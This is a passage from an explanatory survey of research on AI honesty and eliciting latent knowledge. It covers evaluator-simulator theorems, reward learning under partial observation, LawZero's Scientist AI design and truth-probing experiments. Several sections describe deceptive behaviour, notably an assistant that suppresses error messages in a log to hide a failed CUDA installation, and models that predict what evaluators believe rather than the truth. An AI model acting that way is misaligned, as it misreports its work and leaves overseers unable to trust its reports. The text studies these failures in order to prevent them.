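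An AI that is sometimes wrong can still do best by being honest. If a video referee checks every call after the match and never errs, a referee who wants to get as many calls right as possible should always make the call he thinks is most likely right. But developers can't reward honesty this way about something no one can check.

### Mistakes that the AI can predict

Friedl and colleagues next add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess from its own observations, and the AI scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator. A human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

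An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, somewhere in training, the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the AI can read a scale under the pedestal and the evaluator can't. On some training days, the footage shows the diamond but the scale shows the wrong weight. The AI then assigns only a 5% chance to the diamond being there, but a 98% chance to the evaluator saying "there," so answering "there" has an expected score of 0.98 and answering "gone" 0.02. Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

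Random errors are much less harmful. Suppose the evaluator knows where the diamond is but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. An AI that is 95% sure the diamond is gone then expects a score of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 from saying so, and 0.14 from saying "there". Developers therefore have more to fear from a few predictable errors than from more numerous random ones.

The formal version of this theorem concerns the conditions in which the mistakes occur, where an agent with the best possible score must say what the evaluator would say. In conditions absent from training, the agent might keep predicting the evaluator, or do so only for questions that resemble the known mistakes.

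### Perfect feedback

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the developers remove every mistake from the training data. The AI later examines code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. The policies "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" were equally good in training, but they lead to different answers on this code.

Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for this case. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions, and if training does not favor some robustly capable agents over others, then training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

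The proof uses an agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible under all conditions. The evaluator is always right in training, so this agent gets a perfect score and counts as robustly capable there. Indifference means that, for all the developers know, training could output any robustly capable agent, including this one.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty: training may produce an evaluation simulator, but it may also produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability for either outcome, so the chance of getting an evaluation simulator could be one in a million or close to 1.

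As a rough calculation, suppose training is initially three times as likely to lead to the honest agent as to the simulator, and then favours whichever agent fits the labels better, following Bayes' rule. Correct labels fit both agents equally well, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many there are. But a single predictable error, a wrong label to which the simulator assigned a probability of 0.9 and the honest agent 0.1, changes the odds to 1 to 3.

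### Is training indifferent?

Real training produces some networks more readily than others, and developers can add penalties that favour one kind, so it isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense. If training reliably produced the honest agent rather than others with equal scores, the theorem would not apply. But the definition of indifference depends on what the developers know, so a helpful bias would give them no assurance unless someone had established it.

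Christiano and colleagues looked for such a bias and began with simplicity. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the AI's concepts and ours. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator, at least at first. But the dictionary may grow as the AI's picture of the world becomes larger and less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If that model takes a million parameters, the penalty favours the translator when the dictionary takes 100,000 parameters, but favours the simulator when the dictionary takes ten million.

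Penalising computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to do its own reasoning about the footage, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has done. This gives the translator an advantage only if the training questions require hard enough reasoning. The three researchers could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would be hard enough.

A related idea is to penalise a reporter for answering late in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, while the simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes later. But if the robber hacks the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, what the human will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond, so the simulator can answer earlier than the translator.

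Several prize winners proposed starting with a weak predictor, for which honest translation is simple, and then updating the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. This resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because this takes only small changes. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might gradually adopt a fundamentally different method of prediction. Even while the new method has little influence, an honest reporter needs an entirely new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part could be easier than learning that translation.

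These counterexamples don't come with probabilities either. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any conceivable case, because they fear that a method suited to current systems could suddenly fail with more capable ones. That standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but it doesn't show what today's networks are likely to do. Finding that out requires experiments that withhold the true answers from training. The theorems do not require the AI to have goals of its own, and Friedl and colleagues also apply them to the Scientist AI, a proposed system meant to be honest by design. Its defenders therefore need to show that its training is not indifferent.

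### Questions about concepts the AI lacks

All these theorems assume that the AI and its developers share a list of variables. Without a shared list, the definition of honesty no longer applies, because a model with no variable for the diamond has no most probable answer about it. The theorem on truthfulness and honesty also fails, because it is about the AI's best guess.

The mismatch is mild when the AI represents the world as points in space and the human thinks in terms of places, since a simple rule converts one into the other. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that predicts the course of a society from principles that never mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. A question about what one citizen wants would have no obvious counterpart in that AI's model. They worry most about mismatches that have no simple description, and point out that much of the computation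 inside large language models already looks alien.

A mismatch also allows errors that don't come from predicting what people would conclude. A reporter might translate "diamond" as "clear stone of this weight", which fits every label if the training cases include no glass copies. This reporter reads the AI's own model faithfully, but it will report the diamond as present when a thief has replaced it with glass of the same weight.

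People could try to adopt the AI's concepts instead. Christiano and colleagues consider a procedure that finds the network that would let a human make the best predictions. But the best network for predicting footage might not contain the concepts "diamond" or "robber". A person using it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

### Judging work from a log

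Developers train AI systems on judgements of what they do as well as what they say. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an evaluator compares two records of the AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A learning algorithm uses many such choices to infer a return function, which gives a total value to each trajectory (the full sequence of states the AI and its surroundings pass through). The AI then learns to behave in ways that have high returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluator sees only part of each trajectory.

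They use a standard model of choice. If two trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where β is a positive number that measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. With a full view and unlimited comparisons, these probabilities reveal the difference between any two returns. That fixes the return function up to an added constant, which makes no difference to the best behaviour.

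An evaluator with a partial view sees an observation o and has a belief B(s | o), a probability for each trajectory s that could have produced o. The evaluator compares expected returns under this belief. An algorithm that doesn't account for the partial view will infer each trajectory's apparent return, which is how good the trajectory looks to the evaluator.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. With a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, the returns are:

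| After installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | success | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stops | nothing | 1 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA fails openly | error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | nothing | −5 | 1 − 6h |

A hidden failure looks better than an open one when 1 − 6h > −4, that is, when h < 5/6, so the evaluator has to be quite suspicious to remove the incentive to hide errors.

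Suppose first that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that h is 0.5. Then compare a case in which it succeeds one time in ten and h is 0.9. The expected returns are:

| Policy | True, trusting evaluator | Apparent, trusting evaluator | True, suspicious evaluator | Apparent, suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
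| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the more trusting evaluator, it is best to attempt the installation and leave any errors visible, but hiding them looks best to the evaluator. With the suspicious one, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a log with no further output looks like a concealed failure, so the assistant attempts another installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated evaluator's choices, ordinary training produced the policy that looked best to the evaluator in both cases.

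They define these two faults in terms of the evaluator's errors. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return. Hiding errors from the trusting evaluator raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return. With the suspicious evaluator, the open installation cuts the underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5 points. A doctoral student does something similar by spending a whole weekly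 meeting proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two faults cover every case in which appearances lead training astray, provided that each state always produces the same observation. If the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. For any policy,

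apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. Their errors would average out to zero, so every policy's apparent return would equal its true return. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, especially while training is still changing the assistant.

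### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

An algorithm could instead try to account for the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose it knows these beliefs exactly, as a matrix B, and let G be the list of returns. It can then use the comparisons to infer B·G, the expected return of every observation, up to a constant. If another list G′ satisfies B·G′ = 0, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices.

The algorithm can also use the fact that a return is the sum of the rewards of the individual states, which rules out many such lists. Lang and colleagues call the remaining lists the ambiguity. If only the zero list remains, the feedback determines the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can do so.

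In the CUDA example, the feedback still leaves some ambiguity about the returns. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the feedback shows only that their returns average 11. Both returns are actually 11, but the feedback fits equally well with 1 for a success without suppression and 21 for a success with it. If the installation has an even chance of success, an algorithm that adopts the values 1 and 21 would calculate an expected return of 8 with suppression and −1.5 without it. It would therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect.

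In a second example, the log is still incomplete, but there is no ambiguity about the returns. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so a silent log can mean either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried it. The algorithm can still work out the returns by using other logs. Comparisons show that a failed attempt at NumPy lowers the return by one point when it is the first thing the assistant does. Adding this point back to the return for "Python, then a visible failure" gives the return for stopping after Python. If the evaluator gives success a probability of 0.9 when the log is silent, and the expected return of a silent log is 4.5 points higher than that of stopping, then success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

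In four simulated tests, ordinary training never found the truly best policy, while training that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The second method failed in the CUDA example because of ambiguity. One of its three successes was in the same example with different numbers, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs provably cause only small errors in the inferred returns. When there is ambiguity, knowing the evaluator's beliefs can do harm. In one constructed case, a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a policy worse than the one that looks best to the evaluator.

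### Beliefs about features

This method requires a probability for every possible sequence of a computer's states, which no evaluator has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the evaluator's beliefs using a limited number of features. It cites an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval trained the robot to hold its hand there. An algorithm given these people's beliefs could have counted their approval in favour of grasping.

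In this model the true return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator's rating is the same sum with the features that the evaluator believes are present:

true return = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature)

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

The algorithm is given the actual and believed strengths of the features and has to infer their values. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine every true return if the actual features of each possible trajectory are a linear combination of the evaluator's believed features after various observations.

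Suppose the features are "diamond present", worth 10, and "photograph over the lens", worth −5. If the evaluator never notices a photograph, all the ratings are 10 or 0 and contain no information about the value of photographs. If the data also includes one clip in which the photograph slips and the evaluator sees that the diamond has gone, that clip gets a rating of −5. The algorithm can then give −5 to a theft with a perfect photograph too, even though the evaluator would rate its footage at 10.

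One obvious case was enough to settle a hidden one here because the algorithm had only two numbers to learn, and neither could encode a simulation of the evaluator. But the algorithm also needed the information that the perfect photograph was over the lens, which is the kind of latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues were trying to elicit.

Lang and Forré relax this requirement somewhat. The algorithm can use a different list of features from the evaluator's if a linear formula converts that list into the evaluator's features and also gives the right beliefs about each observation. The ratings must still determine the returns under the new list. They suggest taking this list from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, since interpretability researchers already use linear maps to extract recognisable concepts from such representations. The proposal is preliminary,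 and they have not tested it. It would work for the diamond only if a linear formula for "photograph over the lens" remains correct when the photograph is too good for any person to notice.

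## A proposal to train one honest predictor over all statements

The Scientist AI is a design by LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said its premise is that training an AI to be honest would make it safe. The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The design's core is a neural network, the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets a probability of 0.05.

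The Predictor is also supposed to answer honestly about things nobody can check, such as what somebody intended. Lang and Forré tried to correct for the evaluator's mistakes, but here no evaluator rates the answers. Training pushes the Predictor towards the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed body of data. The reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to everything before any data arrives, and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the data, which gives a posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports the posterior, or something close to it, without regard to what its answers will cause. This differs from honesty as agreement with what the system itself takes to be true, because the posterior is a mathematical ideal that the network may never reach. The posterior can also be mistaken, for example if there is little data.

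### From sentences to queries

The design starts from a list of valid statements, which are sentences of natural language, mathematics or code that are definitely true or definitely false. Each has a variable that equals 1 if true and 0 if false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid statements, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are.

The language consists of these statements and everything built from them with "not" and "and". These also provide "or", since "A or B" means "not (not-A and not-B)", so the sentences name an algebra of events. The language includes statements about the system's own published answers, so that the Predictor can take account of forecasts that alter events.

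A query is a pair of sentences, x and y, and the Predictor's answer, Q(y | x), is its probability for y given that x is true. Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, but a great many remain. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, though most are gibberish. The limit means that the permitted queries are not closed under "and", because joining two of the longest gives one that is too long to ask. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the real Predictor, as a neural network, will never be perfectly coherent.

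They call a variable observable if somebody might observe it directly, or if its value follows from things somebody might observe. Rain in Montreal on a given day is observable even if nobody records it. Whether the diamond is really there is also observable, even when the photograph looks perfect, because somebody could open the door. Their examples of unobservable variables are people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs. So "observable" covers much more than "measurable" did for the evaluator with the camera.

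### Facts and records of speech

Most of the text available for training consists of things people said, many of them false. Before training, the design rewrites every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records which source said something, where, and when. For example, the data records that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², which is a true record of a false claim. Anything not clearly a factual observation goes in as a communication act.

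This means the Predictor has to answer both "Would the guard say that the diamond is there?" and "Is the diamond there?" It should answer the first by modeling what people would say. The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues warn about arises only if the Predictor also uses that model to answer the second.

Sorting errors can do lasting damage because the posterior gives probability 1 to anything recorded as a fact, and no later evidence can lower it. A false claim recorded as speech can still lose credibility. Bengio and colleagues say what the sorting must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They expect rare errors and suggest quality checks and extra caution in dangerous uses.

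### How a claim trains a variable that nobody observes

If most records show only who said what, the Predictor needs a way to learn about the world from them. Whenever a source claims y, the hidden variables that explain the record must include whether y is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden variables that may be relevant, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them.

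Suppose the Predictor gives y a probability of 0.5, and gives a newspaper a 0.8 chance of printing y if y is true and a 0.2 chance if y is false. A report of y in the newspaper then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the newspaper prints y, the logarithmic penalty is 0.69. Had the Predictor given y a probability of 0.9, the report would have had a probability of 0.74 and the penalty would have been 0.30. Reducing the penalty on the record therefore raises the probability of y, although nobody has checked y. An unscored proposition gets a kind of indirect score from the records it helps to explain.

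The Predictor could also reach 0.74 by leaving the probability of y at 0.5 and raising the newspaper's chance of printing y when it is false from 0.2 to 0.68. The report would then be unsurprising because the newspaper often prints such claims whether or not they are true. This record alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but other records might. For instance, the second becomes more likely if the newspaper has often contradicted direct measurements.

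Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to favor facts as explanations because people's beliefs usually have causes in the world. A fact such as "compound C has property P" can explain what many unconnected people wrote about the compound. Without that fact, the predictor would have to explain each text separately.

### Asking about the posterior instead of the fact

The accuracy claims depend on whether a statement is deducible, meaning that its probability given the data is exactly 0 or 1. A consequence of recorded theorems is deducible even if nobody has noticed it, though deducing it may take an enormous amount of computation. For deducible statements, Bengio and colleagues use the Predictor as a classifier that returns "true" for probabilities near 1, "false" for probabilities near 0, and "unknown" otherwise. With cutoffs of 0.99 and 0.01, a probability of 0.97 counts as "unknown".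 They argue from their requirements that, with enough data and computation, its classifications of these statements approach those of the ideal posterior, which are all correct.

Most statements are not deducible, and for these the claim is about probability intervals. For example, no record will ever settle whether "the king meant to abdicate" is true of a king who died before he could act. But once the prior and the data are fixed, Bayes' rule determines whether "given the data, the posterior probability that the king meant to abdicate is below 0.9" is true. In the framework, this second statement therefore counts as deducible, even though the first does not and nobody ever wrote the second one down.

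If the Predictor always judged such statements correctly, we could locate the posterior to within about a thousandth by testing ten well-chosen thresholds. We can also use its ordinary answers with a margin for error. If they are never more than 0.05 from the posterior, an answer of 0.30 means the posterior is between 0.25 and 0.35, which is enough for a decision that depends only on whether the posterior is below 0.4.

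The design uses judgements of this kind to decide what to publish. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The surrounding program compares that 30% risk with the risk if it releases nothing, and withholds the answer. Only one of the two risks can ever be checked against events, because the program either releases the figure or doesn't.

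But nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, because it depends on every possible causal model of the world, and in this framework a causal model is a computer program of any length. So in practice "the posterior is below 0.9" has no known answer to score against, just like the statement about the king. For the same reason, nobody can directly measure how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The margin of 0.05 would have to be estimated in some other way, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

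### What is proved and what is assumed

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with exactly one best predictor, the posterior, so that an honest system and an evaluation simulator cannot tie. A predictor that differs from the posterior on even one permitted query, observable or not, must have a higher loss. Training that reliably reached the minimum of such an objective would therefore produce the honest system rather than the simulator.

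Someone still has to build this objective. We can score the Predictor's answers about records against the records themselves, and penalise answers that contradict each other under the rules of probability, but for many hidden facts an interval of answers would still be coherent. The objective has to pick out the one right value using the prior, for an astronomical number of queries whose posteriors nobody can calculate.

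An objective with the right minimum also doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Bengio and colleagues assume that training gets close on the questions people actually ask. Formally, they assume that the share of those questions on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero as training continues. From this they prove that confident answers the posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare. At one setting, such an answer is above 0.99 when the posterior is below 0.98. The proof is only a couple of lines long because this requires a gap of more than 0.01, and the assumption already makes gaps of that size rare.

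Even if only one answer in a million were badly overconfident, people asking a billion questions a day would get a thousand such answers daily. People might also search for questions on which the Predictor fails, and the paper does not cover such deliberate attacks.

The proposal also assumes that factual explanations dominate and that the Predictor has adequate semantics, meaning that it either understands sentences in the intended sense or remains uncertain between the possible readings. Bengio and colleagues argue informally for both assumptions and say developers should test them in any real system. Their paper reports no experiments. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of the design.

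A separate theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous to deploy. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share.

### Two priors and a dead king

Even with a perfect objective and unlimited training, the Predictor would still depend on its prior. Suppose the king spoke only to his secretary, who wrote in a letter whether the king meant to abdicate. The king died that night, and the letter is lost. Three chroniclers had copied the letter's answer, each with an 80% chance of copying it correctly, and all three wrote that he meant to abdicate.

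Consider two priors that treat all of this in the same way. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that the king meant to abdicate. They differ only in the chance that the secretary reported his intention correctly, whatever it was:

| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the secretary was right about the king | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of three chronicles saying "abdicate" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
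| Posterior that the king meant to abdicate | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Posterior with a thousand agreeing chronicles | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "The posterior is below 0.9" | false | true |

Priors A and B agree on the probability of every possible set of chronicles and every possible content of the letter. Further copies would show more clearly what the letter said, but not whether the secretary had understood the king. A Predictor trained with prior A and one trained with prior B could each match its own posterior exactly. Both would then be honest in the design's sense and right about whether their own posteriors are below 0.9. No record could show which of them gave the better answer about the king.

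The design's formal conditions allow this. They require the prior to give every causal model some probability, and both priors here give some weight to the secretary being right and to the secretary being wrong. They also require the data to reveal, in the long run, whatever the observable variables can reveal about the correct causal model, but here those variables reveal nothing about the secretary's insight. Bengio and colleagues mention a harmless case of the same kind, in which no data can distinguish a model where an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one where the pounds determine the kilograms.

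They want the prior to be broad and neutral, and suggest one that favours causal models with short descriptions. To be neutral, it also shouldn't depend on what would happen if someone deployed the resulting Predictor. Neither condition determines how far to trust the secretary. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and if a change of language makes one model ten bits shorter relative to another, their prior odds change by a factor of about a thousand. Enough data can overwhelm a factor of that size for observable questions, but the two priors would still give different probabilities for the king's intention after any amount of data.

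The same thing happened with the diamond, where the footage could fix the probability of each cell but not how to divide a cell between "present" and "absent". A prior divides every cell in advance. This is useful, since people also have to judge intentions without proof and often do it sensibly. But the quality of the Predictor's answers about such matters then depends on the choice of prior, which we cannot check by scoring the Predictor on observable statements.

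### What a sentence is about

So far, "the king meant to abdicate" has stood for a fact about the king. This is also true by definition in the framework, where every statement has a variable that equals 1 when the statement is true. However, the proofs would still hold if an unobservable variable stood for something else with the same connections to the records.

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a famous version of this problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person's word "plus" meant addition and not "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both operations, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

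A sentence about the diamond could have a deviant meaning of the same kind. Suppose that inside the Predictor, "the diamond is there" has its ordinary meaning when people can check, but means "people would believe the diamond is there" when they can't. The Predictor could then report the correct posterior for the sentence under this meaning, fit every record, and still give the same answers as an evaluation simulator.

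In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what gives an AI's output its meaning. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. The bank can show her the network's calculations, but these do not explain why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness. With other training data, the same program might have assessed people's political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the network, adapting another of Kripke's ideas, that a word's meaning depends on its causal history. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs concern credit risk because of the history that produced them.

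This view would help explain why the Predictor's sentence is about the diamond, since its training data came from people who were talking about diamonds. But it doesn't make the answers more reliable. If the history fixes the meaning, a Predictor that answers according to the footage even when the footage fools people is giving false answers about the diamond.

Texts also leave some doubt about what their authors meant. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) prove an upper limit on how often any system that is given only an utterance can recover the speaker's meaning. If there are four possible meanings and the words leave all four equally likely, the limit is 25%, however much text the system has learned from. They separate the uncertainty that context would resolve from the uncertainty that would remain. In an example they take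 from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and a co-worker on the site knows that he wants someone to bring one. The Scientist AI's records restore some of this context by including the speaker, place and date. But a system could understand what every speaker meant and still attach its own probabilities to the wrong fact.

### Compression and coherence

Bengio and colleagues reply that a deviant meaning would be penalized for its complexity. The same words name a fact and appear in people's claims about it, so the most compact representation uses one meaning for both. A hidden second meaning makes the description longer, which must be offset by a better explanation of the data. If the exception in "quus" takes twenty extra bits to state, a prior that halves the probability for each bit makes quus about a million times less likely than addition.

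Kripke rejected an appeal to simplicity because simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant, but cannot show that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Developers can largely ignore that objection, since they need to know whether the system will answer 125 or 5, and simplicity is a reasonable guide to that.

Simplicity is a weaker guide to the intended meaning in the diamond example. The Predictor needs a detailed model of people's beliefs to explain what they write, so a deviant meaning that refers to those beliefs can reuse the model and may need very few extra bits. Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry about using a complexity penalty to discourage the human simulator.

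The other half of the reply, coherence, is a stronger argument. The meaning of a sentence has to fit its paraphrases and translations, the statements that follow from it or contradict it, and any relevant measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect a misread sentence to fit some of these but not all. People with no opinion about the diamond believe neither that it is there nor that it isn't, yet one of the two must be true. Measurements also overturn some beliefs. Doctors used to blame stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until researchers in the 1980s traced many of them to a bacterium. A Predictor that took "stress causes most ulcers" to mean "doctors believe that stress causes most ulcers" would predict the later records badly.

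A subtler misreading, in which "y" means "careful investigators would eventually conclude that y", can pass this test. It fits the history of ulcers and the other overturned beliefs in the data, because investigators did eventually correct them. If the imagined investigators are consistent and reach a conclusion on every question, their conclusions also obey the rules for "not" and "and". The misreading differs from the truth only where even careful investigators would go wrong, and the data contain no corrected examples of those errors. Testing for coherence therefore helps a lot in ruling out a system that repeats ordinary human errors, but much less in ruling out one that predicts an idealised evaluator.

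When the data leave a sentence's meaning unclear, the Predictor is meant to spread its probability over the possible readings, which should make the surrounding program more cautious. This behavior is part of the assumption of adequate semantics. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumption with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said. Such tests could expose a Predictor that confuses those two kinds of question, but a Predictor that misreads sentences consistently could pass them.

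### Knowledge that no sentence expresses

The Predictor can answer only questions that people can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may contain representations that do not correspond to any statement in the language.

They expect to do better with knowledge that the network can put into words. The Explainer has to state the hidden variables behind an answer, and the Predictor's probabilities for these variables are used to compute the final probability. If a plausible explanation did not support its conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent and the loss would rise. An engineer could also check the explanation for signs of deception.

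But the network's inner layers may contain conclusions that its answers do not reveal. The result about unsupported confidence allows this, since it concerns only answers close to 0 or 1. A Predictor that answers 0.5 about the diamond is never overconfident, even if an inner layer contains everything it would need to answer 0.99. Bengio accepts this limitation in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he describes a system that may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Given the design's assumptions, more training should reduce withholding on any question that people can ask, because the Predictor is trained only to match the posterior, and 0.5 is far from the posterior if the data support 0.99. More training does not help in this way with a concept that has no name in the language, because people cannot ask about it.

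## Experiments that withhold the true answers from training

The theorems about partial observation prove that training on an evaluator's verdicts can produce a system that merely predicts those verdicts, but not how often it does. Researchers can study how often this happens by choosing questions whose answers they know and withholding those answers from training. They train the model on a weaker signal instead, such as the answers to easier questions or the readings of a faulty instrument, and compare its answers with the true ones.

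Such a comparison needs a ceiling, which is the same model's score after training on the true answers. If the ceiling is low, the information may not be in the model at all, so failing to extract it is weak evidence against a method. Many of these experiments report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the method separates true from false perfectly but has them the wrong way round. AUROC ignores calibration, so a method that gives every true statement 0.51 and every false one 0.50 has an AUROC of 1.

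### Looking for truth inside the network

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out, without using any correct answers, what a model represents as true. As a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, and theirs returns a probability that the text is true.

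For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers wrote one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's probabilities that these two texts are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The part before the plus sign penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the part after it penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 incur a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 incur 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.6 incur 0.61. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would incur no penalty. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".

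The penalty also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. For evaluation, the researchers chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions, so this one choice did depend on the correct answers.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct answers and the trained probe. Putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of direct answers from a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS works when a model's answers are false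 came mainly from one model.

### Other features that fit the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a text other than its truth would satisfy their consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe incurs no penalty if it gives 1 to the first text and 0 to the second for every even-numbered question on the list, and the reverse for every odd-numbered one. A simple probe may be unable to compute such a property, and training may not find it even if it can. But the loss does not favor truth over these properties, so the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

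The researchers tested this on film reviews, where the correct answer is whether the review is positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the Chinchilla model, CCS's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes instead identified the added word every time. In another test, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model still encoded whether the review was positive or negative.

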